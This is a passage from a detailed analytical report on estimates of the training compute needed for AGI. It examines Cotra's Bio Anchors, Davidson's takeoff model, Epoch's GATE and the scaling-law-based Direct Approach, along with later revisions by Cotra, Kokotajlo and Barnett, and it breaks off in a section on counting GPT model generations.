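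Cotra and Davidson's definition of the requirement weakens this argument. They define it as the compute that would be enough after experts had spent several years working out how to use it, and by 2020 nobody had spent years doing that for 1e25 FLOP. The lack of transformative AI could therefore mean that a run of that size can't produce it, or that nobody had yet found out how. Cutting the distribution gradually between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP makes some allowance for this.

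The lowest anchors have little influence on the median. By the rough calculation above, dropping the lifetime anchor would raise the mixture's median by less than half an OOM. Dropping the short-horizon anchor as well would raise it by about two OOMs, but justifying that would take much stronger evidence than Cotra had in 2020.

### From transformative AI to AGI

The *Takeoff speeds report* describes the target of Bio Anchors as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast. Such an AI could leave some cognitive tasks to people, whereas AGI must be able to do practically all of them. Davidson therefore assumed that AGI would take ten times as much compute to train, which raised the median from 1e35 to 1e36 FLOP.

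He did not derive the factor of ten from anything, but other parts of his model show roughly what it means. His best guess is that AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks with a training run of 1e32 FLOP and all of them with 1e36. If the share rises linearly with the logarithm of compute between those points, a run of 1e35 FLOP gives AI that can perform 80%. The shift of one OOM therefore implies that AI is transformative once it can do about 80% of cognitive work. That seems reasonable, but if 60% were enough to transform the economy, the shift would have to be two OOMs.

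Davidson also cut the probability of needing more compute than evolution, and so more than any of the anchors, from 10% to 4%. This works against the shift, because the six percentage points go back to the anchors. If he shared them out in proportion to the existing weights, the headline median would fall by less than a fifth of an OOM. The cut has a larger effect on the upper tail.

Even after this cut, at least a tenth of the runs in his main simulation do not reach full automation before 2100. The remaining 4% can't account for all of these, so the others must have a high requirement within the range of the anchors, often combined with slow progress in chips, algorithms or spending.

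### Checking the draws against present AI

Davidson ran his main simulation 10,000 times, drawing new inputs for each run. Most inputs came from a range between a conservative and an aggressive value, with an equal chance of falling above or below his best guess. He took the training requirement from the adjusted Bio Anchors distribution.

Some combinations of inputs contradict what AI could do in 2023. If full automation requires 1e30 FLOP and the effective FLOP gap is seven orders of magnitude, AI should be able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 1e23 FLOP. Developers had already completed a training run 30 times that size, and Davidson thought the resulting systems were nowhere near 20%.

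He set the limits much lower than 20%, at 1% of the economy and 5% of research and development. If a combination of inputs implied that AI could already readily automate more than either limit, the program kept the training requirement and redrew the other inputs until the result fell within both. This mainly reduced the gap, whose median fell from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

Davidson exempted the compute requirement from redrawing because Bio Anchors had already lowered the probability of small requirements for much the same reason. Redrawing it would have counted the same evidence twice.

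The two pieces of evidence only partly overlap. Cotra considered the absence of transformative AI after a run of 1e23 FLOP. Davidson checked whether AI could do even a small share of the work after a later and larger run, of about 3e24 FLOP. It apparently could not, which is some further evidence against low requirements, but his procedure doesn't use it for that purpose.

Suppose that 40% of the gaps drawn with a requirement of 1e30 FLOP are compatible with present AI, compared with 80% of those drawn with 1e36. Discarding every conflicting combination as a whole would halve the odds of 1e30 relative to 1e36. Redrawing only the other inputs leaves those odds unchanged and narrows the gap instead. A complete check would therefore have raised the requirement somewhat, mainly by making the lowest values less likely.

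Davidson mentions a similar inference when he sets out the best case for a slow takeoff. He normally uses the requirement to limit how wide the gap can be. Someone confident that the gap is wide could instead conclude that the requirement must be high.

### The best guess and the spread around it

Davidson uses 1e36 FLOP both in his best-guess scenario, which gives every input a single value, and as the approximate median of the distribution in his main simulation. Takeoff lasts about five years in the best-guess scenario, but the median across the simulation is 2.9 years, partly because the simulation includes low compute requirements, which leave no room for a wide gap.

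The distribution around 1e36 FLOP is very wide. The same rough calculation used for Cotra's mixture, again assuming that Davidson shared out the six points proportionally, puts about a quarter of the distribution below 3e33 FLOP and about a quarter above 5e38, so the middle half spans more than five OOMs. The 10th percentile is around 5e30 and the 90th is close to 1e42.

To compare his model with Bio Anchors, Davidson ran it with requirements of 1e33, 1e36 and 1e39 FLOP. The dates for full automation were 2038, 2044 and 2050, so changing the requirement by three orders of magnitude moved the date by six years. With the same requirements, Bio Anchors gives 2043, 2050 and 2062 for transformative AI. The requirement affects the date more in Bio Anchors, partly because that model leaves out early AI's contribution to research.

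These comparisons change the gap as well as the requirement. Davidson paired the three requirements with gaps of 3, 4 and 6 orders of magnitude. He reasons that if AGI needs an enormous amount of compute, that is probably because the hardest tasks require long training horizons, while AI trained on short horizons could still do a lot of valuable work. A wider gap makes full automation arrive earlier in his model, because AI starts helping with research sooner. If the gap had stayed fixed, the date would have moved by more than six years.

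The figures 1e33 and 1e39 are round numbers on either side of the best guess, not the limits of his uncertainty. On the rough calculation, only a little over half of his distribution lies between them.

Davidson acknowledges that his median is higher than some people's, so he also ran the simulation with a median of about 1e31 FLOP. This brought the median date for full automation forward by almost ten years.

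By the same rough calculation, the main distribution puts only about a 12% probability on a requirement of 1e31 FLOP or less. The alternative therefore differs substantially from Cotra's weights. It resembles the view of someone who relies entirely on the short-horizon anchor, which has a median of 1e31 for transformative AI and 1e32 after Davidson's shift.

### Objections to the borrowed distribution

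In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a pre-publication reviewer of Davidson's work says the training requirement comes mostly from Cotra's Bio Anchors and distrusts its comparison between brains and neural networks. The reviewer would not be surprised if a neural network could match the brain with 1% as many connections as the cortex has, because networks may have less noise than brains, can carry out long chains of steps faster, and learn by backpropagation, which works out how each parameter contributed to an error.

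The reviewer did not turn this into a new requirement, but Cotra's formula can be used to estimate the effect roughly. If a model needs 1% of the parameters she assumed and does 1% of the computing per subjective second, training it takes one ten-thousandth of the compute, assuming the same horizon and data in proportion to parameters, as the Chinchilla results recommend. That would lower 1e36 to 1e32. The reviewer makes clear that the 1% is a guess, but Cotra had little more evidence for her factor of ten in the other direction.

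The same reviewer thought the report was close to the best this kind of analysis could do, and compared it to an attempt in 1750 to forecast the industrial revolution without knowing about electricity or aircraft.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes Bio Anchors as the approach with the most rigorous account of mechanisms, but also notes the criticisms that facts about biology may not capture the computation that matters for intelligence and that algorithmic breakthroughs could make compute estimates obsolete. The second criticism applies less to Davidson than to someone who counts only physical FLOP, because he treats better algorithms as extra effective compute. A breakthrough large enough to change which tasks are hard would still undermine his estimate.

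*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents a newer forecasting model, argues that trends in benchmark scores had become better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain. It still considers the older method's record surprisingly good, noting that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used brain compute around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

In Astral Codex Ten in 2026, Scott Alexander found that the stranger anchors had little effect on the estimate because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor he considers most plausible, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. Cotra's figures support this, since the median is 3e34 for the medium-horizon anchor and about 1e35 for the whole mixture.

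Cotra put 35% on anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon one and 35% on higher requirements, including the 10% for more than evolution. Because these weights are equal, removing both leaves the median where it was. Alexander's finding answers critics who thought that worms and genomes had distorted the headline number, but it doesn't show that the medium-horizon anchor is correct. Alexander says it is hard to tell whether the averaging worked as intended or was lucky. Keeping a single anchor would also discard most of the uncertainty.

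Alexander gives another reason for preferring the middle anchor. He considers a horizon of seconds ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds and, by early 2026, were approaching tasks that take a day. His evidence, from the AI testing organisation METR, is about the length of tasks a model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long a model has to run before training gives useful feedback. A model might learn from quick feedback and still complete long tasks, so METR's results don't rule out the short-horizon anchor.

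He also argues that the choice of horizon matters less than the rate of progress. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, but according to the figures Alexander quotes, it actually grew 10.7 times a year. Moving one horizon band changes the requirement by about three OOMs, which take 5.4 years to cover at the slower rate and 2.9 at the faster one. Faster growth means an error in the requirement shifts the forecast date by fewer years, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the requirement itself.

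### The requirement in Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI's 2025 model, *GATE*, takes its compute requirement from the same source. Its default is 1e36.5 effective FLOP (about 3e36), with a range from 1e33 to 1e41. The paper calls the default a rough central estimate from Cotra's report and bases the range on her distribution. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also points out, GATE and Davidson's model both rely on the Bio Anchors method for this input. Their agreement to within half an order of magnitude therefore isn't independent evidence for 1e36.

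The default is about 1.5 orders of magnitude above the median that Davidson reports for Cotra's distribution. Some of the difference may be because GATE's requirement is for AI that can do essentially every task in the economy. The range is also lopsided compared with Cotra's weights, since it extends high enough to include the median of the evolution anchor, which she gave 10%, but not low enough to include the median of the short-horizon anchor, which she gave 20%. Roughly a quarter of her probability lies below 1e33 FLOP.

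The base year is a bigger problem. *GATE* measures effective compute in FLOP with algorithms from the start of 2025. Cotra's estimates are in 2020-FLOP, and the paper mentions no conversion where it sets the requirement. It cites studies that put algorithmic progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 100 over five years. At that rate, 1e36.5 2020-FLOP is only 1e34.5 in GATE's unit. If GATE's default is taken literally as being in that unit, it equals about 3e38 2020-FLOP, roughly 300 times Davidson's best guess.

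Changing the requirement for full automation shifts earlier automation less in GATE than in Davidson's model, where the threshold for 20% of tasks rises in step with the requirement. In GATE, the gap between the start of new automation and full automation is by default 55% of the distance, in OOMs, between the largest run at the start of 2025 and the requirement. The paper puts that run at 5e25 FLOP, nearly 11 OOMs below the default requirement, so the gap is about 6 OOMs and new automation begins at about 1e30.5 FLOP. Raising the requirement by one OOM moves the end of automation up by one OOM in both models, but moves the start up by only 0.45 OOMs in GATE.

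## Estimates from the scaling laws of language models

Davidson's estimate of 1e36 FLOP rests on a comparison between computers and brains. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposes a method that doesn't need this comparison. Researchers have measured how language models' errors in predicting text shrink as developers train larger models on more data. If we knew how small the error must be before a model can do expert work, we could use this trend to calculate the compute required. Barnett and Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI, call this the Direct Approach.

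### How small the error has to be

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because human writing isn't fully predictable. Any loss above that minimum comes from the model's errors.

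Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time to work out whether an expert or a model wrote it. An ideal judge would know exactly how likely each was to write each token, so every token would add a little evidence. When the model's error is small, the average evidence per token roughly equals that error. If the error is 0.01, the odds in favour of the right answer grow by about 1% with each token and reach 10 to 1 after about 230 tokens.

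Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human judge needs some constant multiple of the text an ideal judge would need, and they call this multiple the slowdown factor. A person who notices only a tenth of the available evidence has a slowdown factor of 10.

The k-performance of a model is the average number of tokens a given judge must see before reliably telling the model's work from an expert's. The unit doesn't have to be a token. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program's k-performance is 250. Most games are over by then, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. For text, the relation is roughly:

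k = slowdown × ln(odds at which the judge decides) ÷ (L − E)

L is the model's loss and E is the part that no model could remove. The scaling law that DeepMind's researchers fitted to their training runs for the Chinchilla work gives L:

L = E + A·N^−α + B·D^−β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to its limited data. A training run takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

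The method still requires values for k and the slowdown. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the test because it considers automating science the most likely way for software to transform the economy. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens. In a poll of Epoch AI's staff, the 80% range for the necessary k was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The median for the slowdown was 53, with a 15% chance of a value below 10 and a 15% chance of one above 290.

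Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment that could replace the second guess with a measurement. Volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop once they were 90% sure whether a person had written it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. The researchers could compare the volunteers with an ideal judge, whose performance they can calculate. Barnett and Besiroglu had not run the experiment when they proposed the method. Epoch calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective of its inputs.

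### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration and not one of Epoch's own results. It sets k at 20,000 tokens and the slowdown at 53, both close to Epoch's medians, and the judge decides at odds of 10 to 1. The constants are the ones Epoch lists for the Chinchilla law: A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The error the model can afford is:

L − E = 53 × 2.303 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.0061

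A developer can reach this with a large model and less data or a smaller model and more. Compute is lowest when the size term and the data term are in the ratio β to α, so about 0.00276 of the error comes from size and 0.00335 from data:

N = (306 ÷ 0.00276)^(1/0.34) ≈ 6.9e14 parameters

D = (411 ÷ 0.00335)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.5e18 tokens

Training compute = 6 × N × D ≈ 6e33 FLOP

Barnett and Besiroglu's full formula allows for judges who reach the wrong verdict, which raises the estimate slightly, to about 2e34 FLOP. Epoch's value for A also looks like a mistake, since DeepMind's own fit has 406.4. Correcting only that value raises the estimate to 1.4e34 FLOP.

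The choice of fit matters more. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from a chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. The published constants fitted those points badly. DeepMind's researchers had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and their fitting program had stopped too early, as they later confirmed. The new fit has A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

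With these constants and the same judge, the model needs 8.2e14 parameters and 9.6e15 tokens, or about 5e31 FLOP, which is 130 times less compute than before. The number of parameters hardly changes, but the data falls from about 2,200 tokens per parameter to 12. The two fits are much more alike near the data they were fitted to. For Chinchilla, one implies that a person would need about 540 tokens to recognise its writing, and the other implies about 780.

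Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes the same substitution in Epoch's published notebook. The notebook's assumptions differ somewhat from the interactive model's, but its median requirement also fell by about two orders of magnitude, from 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP.

The guesses about the judge have an even larger effect, as these variations on the example show:

| Tokens the model must survive (k) | Slowdown | FLOP with Epoch's listed constants | FLOP with the 2024 constants |
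|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 53 | 6e33 | 5e31 |
| 5,600 (one average paper) | 53 | 2e30 | 4e28 |
| 200,000 | 53 | 2e40 | 2e37 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 3e38 | 5e35 |
| 20,000 | 290 | 1e29 | 3e27 |

Compute grows steeply with k because the exponents in the scaling law are small. With the listed constants, it grows with the 6.5th power of k, so doubling k multiplies the requirement by about 90, or by about 50 with the 2024 constants. Requiring a model to pass for an expert over ten papers instead of one therefore raises the compute needed by about six orders of magnitude. When Convergence Analysis raised Epoch's range for k tenfold, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2033 to 2057.

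The example's parameter count is within about a factor of two of the 3e14 that Cotra derived from the brain, but the inputs are so flexible that this agreement is little reason to trust either number.

### Why the result is a soft upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model nobody can tell from an expert is at least as competent as the expert. But a model can be that competent and still be easy to tell apart. A Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose, and it would fail the imitation test immediately. Copying experts closely may therefore take more compute than matching their performance in other ways, so the estimate should be an upper bound. The bound is soft because the inputs are uncertain and the scaling law may not hold.

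Epoch wanted a central estimate for its forecasts, so it lowered the bound. It scaled the distribution by 5/7 around 1e25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, this moves every requirement two sevenths of the way towards 1e25, so a requirement of 1e32 becomes 1e30. The worked example falls from 6e33 to about 2e31 FLOP, or from 5e31 to 6e29 with the 2024 constants.

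Epoch reasoned that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high as long as the leading AI systems are still networks that predict the next token. The fraction 5/7 is a judgement, like Davidson's extra order of magnitude for AGI. It reduces the highest requirements the most, which seems reasonable if those come from demanding an unnecessarily perfect imitation.

The unadjusted distribution also assigned some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used. Cotra had dealt with the same problem by cutting off the low end of her distribution, but Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to avoid an arbitrary cut-off. In their model, transformative AI arrives at random, at a rate proportional to the 0.3 power of the compute used in current training runs. If the requirement is T FLOP, developers training at T FLOP would wait a year on average.

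Epoch then updated on a simplified history in which eight years of runs at 1e17 FLOP, two years at 1e23 and one year at 1e25 had produced no transformative AI. Under these assumptions, the chance of this history is about 22% if T is 1e25, 68% if it is 1e27 and 95% if it is 1e30. The update therefore removes most of the probability below 1e25, reduces it over the next few orders of magnitude and leaves it almost unchanged above 1e30.

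### Barnett's own range

Barnett gave his personal estimate in a companion post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. His central range was 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 1e40 a reasonable hard upper bound.

He based the range on what Chinchilla could already do. Someone who thought Chinchilla reasoned coherently over the length of a tweet, but not a short blog post, would infer a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50, and could then follow the corresponding line on a chart up to the length of a scientific paper. This ties the slowdown to a real model's behaviour, although it treats "reasons coherently" and "passes for human" as the same thing.

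Davidson's 1e36 is in 2020-FLOP and is for AGI instead of transformative AI, so Barnett's range and the worked example need two adjustments before they can be compared with it. Two years of algorithmic progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year multiply them by 6.3, and Davidson's own allowance for the harder target multiplies them by another ten. Barnett's range then becomes about 6e31 to 6e36, with 1e36 in its upper part. The worked example becomes 4e35, or 3e33 with the 2024 constants. Epoch's 5/7 scaling would lower those two figures to about 1e33 and 4e31.

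One commenter put the ends of Barnett's unconverted range into Davidson's model and got 2029 and 2044, so a difference of five orders of magnitude shifted the date by fifteen years. Barnett thought his method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, but that the existing models were probably worse.

### Whether passing for an expert means being one

Barnett defends the central premise by arguing that a model less competent than the expert would make mistakes that let a judge detect it, so a model that the judge can't detect makes no such mistakes.

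That argument works for an ideal judge but is weaker for a human one. In the worked example, an ideal judge would recognise the model after about 380 tokens, or less than a page. The model goes undetected for 20,000 tokens because people supposedly miss 98% of the evidence. If they miss a slight overuse of certain words, that has no bearing on whether the model can do science, but they might also miss errors of reasoning.

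An error of 0.0061 per token adds up to about 34 over an average paper. A model could reach that total by being perfect everywhere except at seven places in each paper, where it gave the correct next step a chance of only 1 in 150. It would almost always go wrong at those places, and seven wrong steps could ruin a paper. An expert would probably notice them quickly, so the slowdown for that kind of mistake would be much lower than 53 and the compute required much higher. Barnett and Besiroglu's proposed experiment would also test whether the slowdown is the same for different kinds of text, which the estimate depends on.

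Papers are also only the written record of research. Barnett acknowledges that scientists form hypotheses and run experiments, but argues that a genuinely high-quality paper, free of fraud, is presumably the result of doing those steps properly. But a judge who sees only the text can't check whether it is free of fraud. A perfect imitator of chemistry papers would report a plausible melting point for a new compound, and no reader could tell from the text that nobody had measured it. Text prediction could produce a model that reasons like a chemist, but the model would still need access to a laboratory or to someone who has one. This matters less for Davidson's number than for a forecast of scientific progress, because his definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks.

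Another commenter on Barnett's post raised a concern about data quality. The scaling law describes average loss on internet text, of which scientific writing is a small part. Developers have probably already trained on most of the papers they can get. If they mostly add other material to the training data, later models' average loss could keep falling without the models getting much better at science. Epoch acknowledges that the law comes from internet data, and Convergence Analysis lists whether it transfers to scientific text as an open question.

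### How far the law can be stretched

The runs behind the Chinchilla law used up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so none of them used much more than 5e22 FLOP. The worked example applies the law to a run about a hundred billion times larger.

Small differences between fits grow quickly when extrapolated this far. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for the same loss. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting methods, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. The factor of 130 between the two answers in the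 worked example is therefore unsurprising, and the true uncertainty when extrapolating over eleven orders of magnitude is probably far larger.

The small size of the target makes this worse. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E at 0.03, about five times the 0.0061 by which the example model's loss can exceed E. E is also only the level at which the fitted curve flattens out for one kind of model, so it could include errors that such a model never learns to avoid as well as the true unpredictability of human writing. In that case, the model's text would be more recognisable than the formula implies at any scale.

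Other researchers have examined whether the law is reliable within its normal range. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that DeepMind's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data holds up under various changes to the analysis. However, *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that differences in training setup and curve fitting led to significantly different conclusions. Both findings can be true, because the best ratio of data to parameters can be well established while the loss at enormous scales, which the Direct Approach needs, remains unknown.

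The formula itself may need changing. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified version that usually predicts losses better outside the fitted range. In one test, its error on the predictions furthest outside that range was less than a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, although in another it was only slightly smaller. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that researchers fitted the existing laws to training runs with plentiful data, in which the model sees each text once. A run on 1.5e18 tokens, about a million times as many as Chinchilla's, would probably have to repeat its data or use text written by other models, neither of which the law covers.

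A forecaster could also predict test scores directly from training compute, without using the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) did this for several common tests in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, and it extrapolated better than predicting the loss first and then the score. This method removes the need for an imaginary judge, but it requires a test on which a known score means that AI can do all cognitive work, and nobody has such a test.

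### Models trained by reinforcement learning

The scaling law describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces behaviour that scores well. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. A model can therefore become much more capable while its pretraining loss, the central quantity in the Direct Approach, stays the same.

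Language models have already become more capable with little change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found the same pattern in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and anyone can download their weights. Ivanov compared each model's score on Epoch's capabilities index with the loss of the pretrained model it was built from. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half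 of their progress came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov doesn't know whether the figure also applies to the leading closed models.

These gains may be uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use other tools. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on that situation.

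The highest loss at which a model can do expert work therefore rises as developers get better at the second stage, so a model can reach expert level with more prediction error than the Direct Approach allows. Reinforcement learning also rewards a model for succeeding instead of for writing as a person would, so it can make the model better at the job and easier to tell apart from a person. The Go program fails the imitation test for the same reason. Both points suggest that the real training requirement is further below the bound than it seemed in 2023. The reduction is smaller than it looks, though, because reinforcement learning uses compute that 6 × N × D leaves out.

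Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, still defends the use of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data. OpenAI published its models' losses with the essay. On its test data, GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

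If a loss of 0.70 is attainable, the model at 0.76 was still at least 0.06 above the lowest possible loss when it started to do important mathematics. The worked example requires an error ten times smaller than that. This is some evidence that a model can do expert work long before its text passes for an expert's, though the scales aren't strictly comparable because OpenAI measures loss on its own code. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case, since a model can often check its answers.

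OpenAI's losses have also stopped following a smooth curve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Under a power law, steady growth in effective compute should make each year's fall smaller than the last. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case, effective compute jumped and the power law may still hold. But if better training methods have changed the law's exponents, constants fitted to 2022 models can't give even a rough estimate of the compute required.

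General measures of capability did not speed up at the same time. METR suggested in a December 2026 research note that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. If this hypothesis is correct, forecasters need to know both a model's pretraining loss and how well it uses extra thinking time.

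## Researchers' judgements that the figure should be lower

Some forecasters have lowered the 1e36 FLOP estimate because they judge it too high, given how fast deep learning has improved and what it still lacks. Cotra, one of these forecasters, revised her views in 2022, before Davidson published the model that uses her 2020 distribution.

### Cotra's 2022 update

Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI about ten years earlier, to 2040. Some of her reasons lower the training requirement, by reducing the size of the model, the horizon length or both. Others don't change it. For example, she had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which affects when developers can afford a training run but not how large it has to be.

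The most important reason was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020, she had pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought automating most of the research and engineering in machine learning would be enough. If human researchers are ten years away from training an AI scientist, but first build AI developers that make the field move ten times as fast, they then need only one more year.

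Automating one field should be easier than automating them all, so Cotra expected a smaller model to be enough. She also thought AI development suited training with quick feedback. Developers can train a model on public code, their own companies' code and recordings of programmers' keystrokes. Much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code, whereas a biology paper leaves out some of the thinking and experiments behind it.

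One commenter doubted that a shortage of human labour was holding back AI research. Models had improved surprisingly fast on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but researchers had done this with fairly simple methods and a huge amount of compute. Automated researchers would need that compute too. If the commenter is right, automating AI research would speed it up less than Cotra expected, and the lower bar might be too low.

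Cotra also came to doubt that developers would need long-horizon training. Her main reason for expecting long horizons had been the compute required to train models to learn new skills efficiently, and she had seen little evidence that this amount was falling. Language models could work out from two examples that they should translate English into French, but they already knew both languages, and a bilingual person would also have understood at once. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, took a couple of hours per game to learn things like the paddle moving left and right. She thought a person would understand what was going on within about a minute.

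She changed her view of whether the first transformative models would need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. A model that writes code for AI research may not need to, because its tasks can stay close to its training data.

Finally, she added an anchor called GPT-N, for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Her short-horizon anchor had a central horizon of 32 subjective seconds. Shortening that to about one second, as for a language model, would by itself lower the anchor's median from 1e31 to about 3e29 FLOP. Under GPT-N, developers could still add reinforcement learning, as long as it needed far less data than the original training.

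### How much of the update applies to AGI

Cotra's lower bar redefines the target, so it is no reason to change Davidson's estimate for AI that can do all cognitive work. She was persuaded to lower the bar because AI could speed up research long before it reaches AGI, and Davidson's model already includes that effect. Anyone who cut 1e36 for that reason and then ran his model would count the effect twice.

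The GPT-N anchor, by contrast, gives a lower estimate. If a brain-sized language model could do all cognitive work, developers would need less compute to train it than Cotra had assumed.

Her doubts about long horizons are harder to classify. She gave up long horizons largely because her new target didn't require efficient learning, and in 2023 she called the change of target and the change in horizons heavily entangled. AGI in Davidson's sense has to do every cognitive task, including jobs that consist largely of learning unfamiliar things, so someone who keeps his target can accept only part of her reduction.

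A lot depends on how large that part is. Shortening the horizon from about nine hours, the middle of Cotra's medium band, to one second lowers the compute by 4.5 orders of magnitude. Making the model ten times smaller lowers it by another two under the Chinchilla rule.

### Kokotajlo's 3e29

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, was already using a median of 3e29 FLOP in 2021, when he wrote a story about the next five years of AI. Davidson's figure is more than three million times larger. Kokotajlo explained his reasons in Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 written debate with Cotra and Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil.

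He had become less convinced by the comparison with the brain and no longer thought AGI would need around 100 trillion parameters. He also expected developers to train models mostly on short tasks and a little on long ones. In his example, a model learns from 100 trillion predictions of what happens next and then from 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds, or about twelve days.

If each prediction takes one subjective second, each stage lasts 1e14 subjective seconds, so the long tasks only double the compute. Using long tasks for all 100 trillion data points would take a million times as much compute as the first stage. But 100 million long tasks is a guess, and even that many would amount to three million years of experience.

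Kokotajlo had also tried to make the disagreement with Cotra more concrete. He described five things researchers could do with a trillion times more compute than they had in 2020 and asked critics why these wouldn't produce transformative AI. He then asked whether a version with only a million times more compute would be much less likely to work. If the same doubts apply to both versions, it makes little sense to put much probability on the requirement falling between the two amounts. The requirement could still be high, since the doubts could be justified for both.

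When Kokotajlo put 3e29 into Davidson's model, he also advised reducing the effective FLOP gap from 10,000 to 100. With the original gap, AI would be able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 3e25 FLOP, just ten times the largest run Davidson counted in 2023. The smaller gap would raise that requirement to 3e27 FLOP.

He also suggested doubling the parameter for how much algorithms improve with more research, because he thought this fitted the evidence better. With all three changes, the model had AI automating 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress becoming explosive in mid-2028. That date therefore depends on the other changes as well as the low compute requirement.

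### Barnett's 1e32 and the views of safety researchers

In May 2023, Barnett put his median for transformative AI at about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, near the middle of the range he had proposed from scaling laws. He lowered the Direct Approach's result by a few orders of magnitude because that result was an upper bound. His standard deviation was about three orders of magnitude, which puts roughly two thirds of his distribution between 1e29 and 1e35.

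Barnett's estimate is closer to Davidson's when both are put in the same terms. Adjusting for three years of algorithmic progress, at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, converts Barnett's 1e32 FLOP to about 1.6e33 2020-FLOP. Davidson's allowance for the harder target raises this to 1.6e34, less than two orders of magnitude below Davidson's median of 1e36. If Barnett's distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of it lies above that median after the same adjustments.

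Barnett later considered a 1e30 FLOP training run before 2030 somewhat more likely. On his distribution, a run of that size has about a 25% chance of being enough, not counting algorithmic progress after 2023.

A commenter on Davidson's work suspected that most AI safety researchers would choose lower figures. Based on an impression rather than a survey, the commenter put the 15th and 85th percentiles of their views at 1e29 and 1e33 FLOP, centred on the same 1e31 as Davidson's alternative distribution. The commenter urged Open Philanthropy to find out why it disagreed with these researchers.

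Another participant pointed out that people who expect powerful AI soon may be more likely to go into safety research. Kokotajlo replied that most other people are biased the other way because they don't want to sound like crackpots. He preferred to argue about the compute requirement directly.

Cotra had noticed similar pressures on herself. Most of her friends believed in short timelines, and she constantly heard that hers were too long but very rarely that they were too short. She also suspected she might be changing her mind too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable. These researchers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

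### Counting model generations

By the 2023 debate, Cotra agreed that the best question to ask about the requirement was roughly how many more jumps between GPT models it would take. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone familiar with GPT-3 and GPT-4 can judge how many more improvements of that size would lead to AGI.
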